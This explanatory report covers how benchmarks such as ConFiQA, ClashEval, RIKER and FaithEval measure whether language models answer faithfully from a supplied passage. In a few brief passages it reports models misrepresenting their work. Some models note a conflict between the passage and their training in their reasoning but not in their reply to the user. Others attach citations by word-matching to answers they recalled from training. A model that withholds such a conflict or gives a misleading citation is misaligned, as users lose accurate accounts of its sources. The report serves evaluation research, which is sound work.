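# Measuring faithfulness of language model answers in short-form question answering

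## What does it mean for a short answer to be faithful to its context?

People often give a language model a text along with their question, such as a contract, a news article or a page from a manual, and want an answer drawn from it. This text is called the context. An answer is faithful when the context supports it, whether or not the answer is true.

Many tests of faithfulness call for a short-form answer, a few words that make one checkable claim, such as a name or a date. In Natural Questions, a widely used collection of queries that people typed into Google, the expected answers average 2.16 words, according to *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). A long-form answer, such as a summary or report, runs to several sentences or more and makes many claims.

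A model can draw its answer from the context or from its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and the model can recall without any context. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents that look relevant to the question, and the software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A typical prompt contains a one-line instruction, eight Wikipedia passages and the question. This method lets a model answer from private or recent documents that were never in its training data, but the model may still answer from its parametric knowledge instead.

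### Faithful, true and correct

If the context says "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" and the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer "Melbourne" is faithful but false, while "Canberra" is true but unfaithful because nothing in the passage supports it. If the passage were instead about Australian wildlife and mentioned no capital, any city would be an unfaithful answer, including Canberra, and the only faithful reply would be an abstention such as "unknown".

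| Capital given in the passage | Answer | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" | yes | yes |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | yes | no |
| Melbourne | "Canberra" | no | yes |
| Melbourne | "Sydney" | no | no |
| none | "Canberra" | no | yes |
| none | "unknown" | yes | makes no claim about Australia |

The last column is factuality, which is whether the answer is true of the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give an example like the Melbourne one. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, a user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model replies "Paris". They class the reply as a hallucination even though it is true. They also point out that an evaluator needs only the text the model received to judge faithfulness, but needs an authority on the facts from outside the model to judge factuality,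 and people may dispute which authority to trust.

Correctness is a third property. An answer is correct when it matches the benchmark's reference answer, which depends on what the benchmark's makers want to measure. For the second row, the reference answer is "Melbourne" if they are testing whether models follow the passage, and "Canberra" if they are running a trivia quiz. Reference answers can also go out of date. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, report a system that answered "2018" when asked when Clemson University last won the national football championship. The passage it cited supported this answer, listing wins in 2016 and 2018, but the answer counted as wrong because the reference answer was "2016".

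An answer can also be faithful without being correct. If a search fails to retrieve the right document and the model says that it lacks the evidence, its reply is faithful but doesn't match the answer key. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering inside companies, accounts for this case and for responses that contain the expected answer but add unsupported claims.

Published work does not distinguish these terms consistently. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on deliberately defective contexts, separates "factual hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination" as above. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses "factuality" as an umbrella term that includes agreement with a supplied document. Evaluations of long answers often call that agreement "grounding".

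The reason to prefer "Melbourne" is that, in ordinary use, the documents often contain better information than the model has. A company's current refund policy overrides any policy in the model's training data, and a reader who knows that the answer came from the document can check it there, though the document itself may not deserve trust. Many users would still be best served by "The passage gives Melbourne, but the capital is Canberra." However, a strict test of faithfulness would fail the second half of that sentence, and an answer of one or two words has no room for it. The Melbourne case therefore tests whether a model keeps to its source when told to, not whether it should do so in every application.

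### The test of support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal test. A source *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*," whether or not the reader believes *s*.

A short answer cannot go into this test as it stands. "Melbourne" is a word, and a word is neither supported nor unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues use the example of a user who asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a system that replies "25 years old". The fragment becomes checkable only once the question completes it: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." They call the completed sentence an explicature. So the thing to check is the statement that question and answer make together. Write *C* for the context, *q* for the question,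 *a* for the answer and *s(q, a)* for the completed statement. Then:

*a* is faithful to *C* if and only if *C* entails *s(q, a)*.

*C* entails a statement, in the everyday sense, if someone who accepted everything in *C* would have to accept the statement too, without bringing in outside facts about the matter.

Searching the passage for the answer string is a poor test of faithfulness. A passage that says "Parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927" contains the word "Melbourne" but does not support "The capital of Australia is Melbourne." String search can also miss answers that the passage supports without stating them. The source in the Harrison example gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release, November 1968. Subtraction gives his age, 25, so Rashkin and colleagues count the statement as supported, even though the number 25 appears in the source only as a day of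 the month.

How much inference to allow is partly a matter of judgment. Rashkin and colleagues mention a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy. The definition allows for this judgment by requiring assent "with a chosen level of confidence". It also specifies a time for each statement, since the meaning of a phrase like "the last time Clemson won" changes from year to year.

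In their human evaluation, annotators first decided whether they could understand a reply from the conversation alone, with the source hidden. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the reply. Hiding the source made annotators stricter, because people who can see it tend to use it to fill gaps in a vague reply. Bohnet and colleagues also automated the check. They had a classifier estimate whether the passage entails the question and answer together, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as support.

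For an answer with several claims, the test applies to each. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write a rule of this form, although they apply it to a list of reference answers where *C* stands here. With the context put in, an answer is unfaithful if

there is a claim *c* in claims(*a*) such that *C* ⊭ *c*,

where ⊭ means "does not entail". This is a weaker condition than contradiction, *C* ⊨ ¬*c*. The Melbourne passage contradicts "Canberra", if we take it that a country has one capital. The wildlife passage merely fails to support it. Both answers are unfaithful. Factual correctness works differently in their scheme: an unsupported detail counts against an answer only if it is false.

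Abstention needs a separate rule because "unknown" makes no claim about Australia for the passage to entail. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) hold that a model should answer correctly when the context is sufficient, meaning that it contains what the model needs to answer the question, and abstain otherwise. Under this rule, "unknown" is the right reply to the wildlife passage but an error on the Melbourne passage, where an answer was available.

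The entailment test depends only on the texts, not on how the model arrived at its answer. If the passage gives the answer as Canberra and the model replies "Canberra", the reply passes even if the model ignored the passage and recalled the fact from training. An answer that misreads the passage fails, even if the model relied on the passage to produce it. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) uses "faithful" more loosely than this report does, calling a model "faithful but wrong" when it uses a passage but misreads it.

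Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning a model writes out reflects the process that produced its answer. An answer can be faithful to its context even when the explanation is unfaithful in this sense. For example, a model could take "Melbourne" straight from the passage and then invent a line of reasoning for it. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to faithfulness to the context.

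### Why closed-book tests measure something else

Several well-known short-answer benchmarks are closed-book, meaning that the model is given only the question. FACTS Parametric, one of the four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard, has 2,104 questions, each about a single fact that appears in Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because models have very probably trained on it, and kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed to answer from memory. A high score shows that a model recalls obscure facts well, but not that it is faithful, because there is no passage to be faithful to. Excellent recall might even lead a model to answer "Canberra" when the prompt contains the Melbourne passage.

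The leaderboard's December 2025 scores suggest that a model can be much better at grounding answers in a document than at answering closed-book questions, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 percent on the grounding part and 30.7 percent on the closed-book part, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent on grounding and 57.1 percent closed-book. The comparison is rough because the two parts also differ in answer length, with long answers for grounding and short ones for closed-book questions, but it still shows that neither score can be used as a substitute for the other.

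### Why researchers test short answers, and what report writers need to know

Researchers like short answers because they are easy to check. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, note that models often write long replies containing dozens of factual claims. They avoided this by writing 4,326 closed-book questions that each have one indisputable answer. A language model then graded every reply by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers read 300 of the graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. Short answers also make tests with a context easier to grade, because each answer makes one statement, which the evaluator compares with one passage.

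*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* notes that people can annotate short answers more easily and consistently, but users tend to prefer fuller ones. Fuller answers can include information that the supplied text does not support. In the paper's opening example, a model was asked where the band One Direction is from. It answered London, which matched the reference answer, but also added Mullingar, in Ireland, which was true but not supported by the supplied text.

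Summaries can also contain true information that is missing from their source. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built test cases by inserting facts into sound summaries of news articles. In one, they added the phrase "a city of the United Kingdom" to a summary about an arrest in Belfast. The added fact is true, but it does not appear in the article. A model cannot make this kind of mistake in a test that accepts only a name as the answer.

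Someone who deploys a model to write ten-page briefings from a set of files, or who picks one using a long-form benchmark such as the one in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025), may care whether a whole document is free of unsupported claims. Suppose the files support 98 percent of a model's short answers. If the same rate held for every claim in a thirty-claim briefing, and the claims were independent, only about 55 percent of briefings would contain no unsupported claim. Both assumptions are doubtful, because the rate may change when the model has to keep track of many facts, and one error may lead to another.

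There is evidence of both effects in closed-book answering. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 fairly small models the same questions one at a time and five to a query. Nearly all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the long replies, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent on the first fact to 30.1 percent on the fifth, and one error tended to follow another. These figures measure recall from training. A model with the facts in its prompt might lose less accuracy, or it might depart from its documents as the answer gets longer.

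Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether accuracy in short answers correlates with accuracy in long ones. For answers tied to a source, Bohnet and colleagues worked from the hypothesis that progress on short answers "will extend naturally into more complex tasks". They also named some complications, such as deciding which statements in a long text need support at all and handling a statement that draws on several sources.

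## How do tests tell an answer read from the context from one recalled from training?

When a passage agrees with what a model has learned, an answer that matches the passage does not show whether the model read it there or recalled it from training. The difference matters when documents change, because a model that relies on recall may keep naming a company's former chief executive even when the prompt contains the announcement of a new one. Many question-answering datasets are poor tests of this because they take their passages from Wikipedia, which models have also trained on.

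Researchers have two main ways to distinguish reading from recall. One is to edit a passage to contradict what the model has learned, so that reading and recalling lead to different answers. The other is to invent the subject matter, so that the model has nothing to recall.

### Passages that contradict what the model has learned

A counterfactual context is a passage that someone has edited or written to contradict common knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, produced such passages in bulk by entity substitution, which means swapping one name, date or number for another. The procedure has four steps:

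1. Take a question from Natural Questions with a passage that contains its answer. Keep it only if the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Pick a different answer of the same type at random from elsewhere in the dataset.
3. Replace every mention of the original answer in the passage with the new one, which becomes the reference answer.
4. Ask the model the question with each version of the passage, and analyse only the questions it got right with the original.

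One test question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage says that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the edited passage replaces Germany with Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" almost certainly took the answer from the passage, while one that answers "Germany" recalled it from training.

Longpre and colleagues summarise the replies with the memorisation ratio:

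*M* = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

where *o* is the number of questions for which the model still gives the original answer, and *s* is the number for which it gives the substituted one. Suppose that two models each answer 800 questions correctly before the swap, and reply as follows after it (the counts are invented):

| Reply after the swap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer (*o*) | 120 | 20 |
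| Substituted answer (*s*) | 480 | 80 |
| Some other answer | 200 | 700 |
| Memorisation ratio | 120 / 600 = 0.20 | 20 / 100 = 0.20 |

The ratios are equal, but Model A followed the passage on 60 percent of the questions and Model B on 10 percent. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of other answers.

Those other answers have several causes. When an edited passage said that the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", a model replied "the oiled bird", which was neither in the passage nor the true meaning ("The Crazy Chicken"). Some came from strict scoring, which did not accept "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Longpre and colleagues also replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This creates no conflict, but the model they tested still gave some other answer at least 15 percent of the time. Part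 of the effect of a swap may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than a clash with what the model has learned.

Another weakness of the ratio is that a low value may mean only that the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Step 4 does not rule this out, because a model can answer correctly by reading the original passage. A closed-book test beforehand would show what the model knows, and several later benchmarks include one.

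The 2021 scores are now of historical interest because Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an early Google language model, after training it further on question answering. On questions similar to the training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also reported low ratios, under 4 percent on Natural Questions, for a system trained with several passages per question. Reliance on memory therefore depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model.

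In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to chains of facts. Their benchmark, ConFiQA, starts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). They chose subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would know the facts well. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words containing each true fact, and software then replaced the last part of the triple throughout the text. They started with the true version because a model told to include a false fact might ignore or contradict it.

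ConFiQA has three tasks of 6,000 questions each. In the single-hop task, each question depends on one fact, which the passage misstates. The multi-hop task requires a chain of two to four facts, one of them false. For example, one question asks for the currency of the country where the film *Gully Boy* originated. The passage says the film originated in the United States instead of India, so the faithful answer is the US dollar.

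In the multi-conflict task, every fact in the chain is false. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. A model that relies on training for both facts answers "Charles III". A model that takes Moore's citizenship from the passage but recalls who leads the United States might answer "Joe Biden", who was president when the benchmark appeared. Only a model that takes both facts from the passage answers "Željko Komšić".

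The models from 2024 did badly. GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to 12.1 percent of single-hop questions and 1.6 percent of multi-conflict questions, compared with 61.5 and 38.8 percent for Meta's much smaller and older Llama 2 7B. Bi and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are more confident in their parametric knowledge, but say the trend needs further testing.

These scores are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on prompt wording and because the automatic edits leave visible errors in the passages. When Bi and colleagues attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", the single-hop score of Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 24 to 58 percent, although that of Llama 3 8B fell slightly. The altered *Gully Boy* passage contains the words "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the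 software read "in" as an abbreviation of India. A model that rejects such a passage might still use a well-written document. PFaithBench, the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, nevertheless draws on these pairs of true and false passages.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the passage departs from the truth. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, and produced several false versions of the passage for each. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed names slightly, significantly or comically. For example, "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

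They also asked each question without a passage to see what the model would answer on its own. They could then count how often the model followed a wrong passage when its own answer was right, and how often it kept its own wrong answer when the passage was right. A model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score on a test that counted only the first kind of error.

One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for a certain use. The correct answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It adopted the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the figure was 300 mg. The other models followed a similar pattern. The further the passage's answer was from a model's own, the less often the model adopted it. Models also adopted the passage's answer less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own.

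Overall, when the passage was false and the model's own answer had been right, GPT-4o followed the passage 61 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31 percent. When only the passage was right, both models followed it about 90 percent of the time.

GPT-4o thus seems to favor its recalled answers in ConFiQA but the passage's false claims in ClashEval. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, since ConFiQA uses famous facts while many ClashEval questions are obscure. Scoring may also contribute, because ConFiQA gives no credit to a reply that also mentions the original answer, so a model fails if it reports the passage's claim and then corrects it.

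In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) took 3,629 questions about dated news events and had a model write a fluent news-style passage supporting a false answer to each. Some events happened before the tested models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end) and some happened after. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer when the prompt allowed it to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed.

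| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

Every model accepted more falsehoods about events it could not have learned of in training than about earlier ones. But knowledge does not explain all the differences between models. In a closed-book test on the earlier events, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini answered similar numbers of questions correctly (1,139 and 1,091 out of 1,825), yet GPT-4.1-mini adopted false answers more than twice as often. The two models seem to handle conflicts between the context and their training differently.

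### Documents about an invented world

Researchers can ask about things that no model has encountered, instead of contradicting what a model knows. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, does this with a benchmark called RIKER. Roig starts from the answers, whereas most benchmark makers start from documents and pay people to find the answers in them.

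A program fills a database with invented people, properties, rents, dates and the relations between them. It then uses the database to write leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, with templates that vary the style and the order of sections. The program draws names from shared lists and keeps the relations consistent, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and have a staff evaluation. Finally, it generates questions whose answers it can look up or calculate from the database.

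RIKER has three groups of questions. Questions in the first group can be answered from a single document, for example by finding the monthly rent in a given lease. Those in the second require the model to combine documents, for example by counting all of one landlord's leases. Those in the third have no answer because they are about people who don't appear in any of the documents, or about details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply to these is "Unknown" or "N/A".

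Software scores the answers by comparing names, numbers or lists with the database, so the benchmark needs no judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers). If the questions leak into training data, anyone can generate a new set. Roig tested four models on four separately generated sets of documents. The three stronger models' scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points from set to set, and the weakest model's scores varied by 6.1.

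Roig ran 33 models, all with downloadable weights, and put the whole document collection in the prompt. The table shows results for five of them with 369 documents, or about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

| Model | Correct, one document | Correct, several documents | Invented an answer when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 94.8% | 68.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.0% | 80.8% | 9.6% |
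| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83.4% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 32.1% | 14.9% | 96.3% |

GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers over twice as often. The gap was wider in a larger test with 150 questions of each kind in every set, where GLM-4.5 invented answers 2.1 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 17.3 percent of the time. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown this difference.

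Models can also invent many more answers when the prompt is longer. GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2 percent of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, 22.9 percent at 128,000 and 78.6 percent at 200,000. A larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), found that every model invented some answers even under the best conditions and that the rate rose steeply as the context grew.

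A correct answer in RIKER is good evidence that the model read the documents. The model could have guessed, especially on questions such as which of two landlords has more leases, but it could not have recalled the answer, because it learned nothing about these landlords in training. For the same reason, RIKER does not test what a model does when a document contradicts something it has learned. A model could score well on RIKER and still answer "Canberra" when a passage says the capital of Australia is Melbourne. The documents are also tidier than real company files, with no scanning errors or contradictions.

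### Support found after the fact

Both methods measure what a model tends to do across many questions, but they cannot show where a particular answer came from when the passage and the model's knowledge agree. This matters for systems that cite their sources, because a citation suggests that the answer came from the cited document. The model may have recalled the answer first and then looked for a document that fits it.

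*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the prompt contains one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the answer is supported, but the output is the same whether the model read the answer there or matched the document to it afterwards. If the model cites the nightlife document, it has probably matched the word "Berlin" without checking what the document says about the city.

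Wallat and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense than this report. For them, a citation is faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. They call support alone "correctness".

The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, citing the five documents in its prompt. The researchers took short phrases that the model had attached citations to, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each phrase to the end of a different document. They then ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase. The added phrase made no claim on its own, so it gave the model no good reason to cite the document.

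The model cited 12 percent of the altered documents when the researchers had chosen them at random, 57 percent when it had classified them as relevant but not cited them, and 55 percent when it had cited them for something else. These percentages count only cases where the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer.

The results show that this model often attached citations by matching words. They are weaker evidence that it had recalled the answers from training, since a model could read the answer in one document and cite another by mistake. A document about penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" might also look like an answer to a question about the biggest penguin. The 57 percent figure comes from documents altered to attract citations, so the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful may differ. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one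 model and assumed that the added text does not change how it arrives at its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an added control and estimated that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two post-rationalised at about the same rate as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This is expected if the reward depends only on the answer, because a recalled answer then gets the same reward as one taken from a document.

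Another test is to change the cited document and check whether the answer changes. If "Berlin" is replaced with "Bonn" in the first document and the model still answers "Berlin", the document was not necessary for that answer. If the model switches to "Bonn", it must have used the edited document, but it may not have used the original. A model could answer from memory when the passage agrees with it, and use the passage only when it detects a conflict.

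Whether a model read an answer from the document or recalled it from training may not matter much to someone who only wants to check that the document supports the answer. It matters more for predicting how the model will handle other documents. If an evaluator tests a model only on passages that agree with its training, a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will handle a policy revised after that training.

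### Do counterfactual tests reward repeating falsehoods?

ConFiQA gives a model credit for saying that Željko Komšić leads the United States. Wu and colleagues, however, argue that models should not blindly repeat what they find in a context. They mention Google's AI search summaries, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably after retrieving satirical or mistaken pages. ClashEval therefore counts it as an error when a model knew the right answer but repeats a false passage, so answering "45" to the olanzapine question counts as repeating a dangerous mistake.

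Arguably, the right answer depends on the instruction. If a user asks what a document says, the right answer is what it says, even if the document is wrong. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests the same 959 questions under an ordinary prompt and under one that tells the model to be faithful to the context. Under the second prompt, the model should give the false answer when the passage is false and abstain when the passage does not settle the question. In the latter case, abstentions rose from 12 percent under the ordinary prompt to 78 percent under the second, but accuracy fell from 99 to 91 percent when the passage supported the true answer.

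Some users, such as fact-checkers, need a model to report a document's claims accurately even when they are false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a version of Claude Sonnet reported the claims of official-sounding documents as written 66.7 percent of the time when they conflicted with what it had learned, compared with about 99 percent when they agreed. When the model reasoned step by step first, these rates fell to 10.3 percent for conflicting claims and 42.4 percent for agreeing ones, and it often treated the source as a parody or thought experiment. Even if its doubts about the document are sound, a model that does this has failed to report what the document says.

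This reply works only if the prompt restricts the model to the passage. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues used a strict prompt that tells the model not to rely on previous knowledge and a loose prompt that invites it to use its own judgment. GPT-4 followed the passage less often under the loose prompt. When a prompt leaves the choice open, a model that declines to repeat a falsehood from the passage may be responding sensibly to the request.

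Some prompts mix the two instructions. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was reliable, and then either answer from it or abstain. For events before the knowledge cutoff, this prompt raised the share of false answers from 33.9 to 87.0 percent for o4-mini, and from 42.7 to 74.8 percent for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave fewer correct answers when the passage was true (62.5 percent instead of 92.3), mostly because it abstained more. Lai and Huang count every false answer as a failure, even though the prompt gave the passage priority, whereas FaithEval's counterfactual task counts the passage's answer as correct. Scores on either kind of test therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and repeating a false answer from the passage can raise one score and lower the other.

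Another reply is that new or private facts often conflict with what a model learned in training. Many of ConFiQA's questions concern things that change, such as who runs a company, coaches a team or governs a country. Its data list Joe Biden as the US head of state, which was true in 2024 but not in 2026. A passage naming his successor would contradict what a model trained in 2024 had learned. If the model answered from its training instead of the passage, it would give users outdated information. Counterfactual tests can reveal this tendency before the facts change.

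This defence is strongest when the false claim could be a recent change. No recent event could make Taiwan an enemy of the United States in the First World War, but a model that rejects that claim might readily accept the name of a new chief executive. Plausible edits are better for this purpose, but they raise the original worry again. On questions about events after its cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer 86.9 percent of the time when the passage was true, and the planted answer 92.0 percent of the time when it was false. A model with nothing to check a passage against usually has to accept it or abstain.

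Researchers can avoid part of the dilemma by giving models credit for pointing out the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on passages that contradicted facts the models had shown they could recall. The models wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then chose an answer from a list. This format keeps the answer short but leaves room for a warning. A test could score the answer against the passage and score the warning separately.

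Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Those that did usually kept the answer learned in training, although some followed the passage anyway. Most responses that followed the passage did not mention the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, so someone who read only the reply would often not have learned of it.

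## What do models do when the context has no answer, two answers or a false one?

Most of the tests described so far give the model one passage with one clear answer. A real search is often less tidy. It may return pages that are on topic but leave out the detail the user wants, or two pages that disagree. FaithEval covers both of these problems as well as false passages. Ming and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Salesforce, presented it at a machine learning conference in 2025. It has about 4,900 questions in three sets:

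- about 2,400 with an unanswerable context (FaithEval's name for an insufficient one), which is on topic but lacks the answer
- 1,500 with an inconsistent context, in which two documents give different answers
- 1,000 with a counterfactual context, which supports a false answer to a school science question

### What the model sees

Every prompt describes the model as an expert in answering questions from retrieved text and includes the instruction to "respond with the exact answer, using only the information provided in the context". For unanswerable contexts, the prompt adds: "If there is no information available from the context, the answer should be 'unknown'." For inconsistent contexts, it adds that the answer should be "conflict" if the context contains "conflicting information or multiple answers". The counterfactual questions have no extra instruction, but they are multiple choice,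 with three to five options.

One of the unanswerable contexts is about commuting in Dallas. It says that 78.5 percent of commuters drove to work alone in 2009, and that in 2015 an estimated 12.8 percent carpooled and 3.5 percent used public transport. The question is whether carpooling or transit was the larger group in 2009. The reference answer is "unknown" because the passage does not entail either answer, although the 2015 figures make "carpooling" a sensible guess.

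In one example of an inconsistent context, two documents name the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. One correctly calls it Richard Parker, and the other calls it William Shakespeare. The reference answer is "conflict".

A counterfactual question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage is an invented history of magnetic wood, in which 16th-century philosophers notice that lodestones attract some kinds of wood and Scandinavian shipbuilders put magnetised wood in their ships. The reference answer is "Wood is magnetic", and another option is "Wood is buoyant".

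### How the researchers built and checked the passages

Ming and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the altered passages. For the unanswerable set, they took questions, answers and passages from ten existing datasets, including Natural Questions and collections based on news stories, textbooks and biomedical articles. They told GPT-4o to check each passage sentence by sentence and remove any that mentioned the answer, adding a replacement only if the text needed one to stay coherent.

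Most of the passage therefore remains, and the model has to detect that one detail is missing. Some tests make this much easier. According to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), all 97 unanswerable questions in one competition's evaluation set came with empty passages. A system could get full marks on them by replying "I don't know" whenever it received no text.

The inconsistent set uses the same ten datasets. For each question, GPT-4o invented a new answer and rewrote the passage to support it, and the researchers joined the rewritten passage to the original. They built the counterfactual set from ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions without passages. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs supporting it, including some distracting ones, without mentioning the other options.

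A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked whether each passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also judged every question in the inconsistent set, and the researchers kept the questions that a majority approved. Human annotators checked the unanswerable set in a similar way and agreed with one another more than 98 percent of the time.

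The counterfactual passages had a weaker check. Software tested whether all the words of the intended answer appeared somewhere in the passage, a method that had agreed almost perfectly with human judgments in a pilot study. When Ming and colleagues required the exact answer phrase, only 68.9 percent of the passages passed, but the models' results on these followed the same pattern as on the full set.

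FaithEval's labels seem to have attracted little published criticism, but some of the paper's examples are debatable. According to the printed extract about magnetic wood, shipbuilders believed magnetised wood helped with navigation and stability, and magnetism "adds an extra layer of intrigue" to why a branch may stay afloat. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that branches float because wood is magnetic. A model that picks this option may be choosing the only one the passage mentions, rather than one the passage entails. People scored 95 percent on a held-out subset of the counterfactual questions, so the intended answer is usually obvious, but this does not show that the passage strictly supports it.

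Another question, from the inconsistent set, is "Where can I get a free computer?" One document says that Wake Forest University gives new students a ThinkPad, and the other says that Harvard gives them a MacBook Pro. Both could be true, and the most useful reply would name both universities. But the instruction calls for "conflict" whenever there are multiple answers, so a model that replied "Wake Forest or Harvard" would get no credit, even though the context supports both parts of that answer.

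### How the models of 2024 did

Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024 and counted a reply as correct if it mentioned the reference answer. The table shows eight of the models, with their accuracy on the two sets that require a special reply and their rank on the counterfactual set.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual (rank out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
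| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% | 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% | 9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1 |

Every model scored lower on the unanswerable contexts than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, dropped the most. It answered 75.8 percent of the questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1 percent, but abstained on only 7.4 percent of the unanswerable questions. As in RIKER, a model's accuracy on answerable questions was a poor guide to whether it would notice that an answer was missing.

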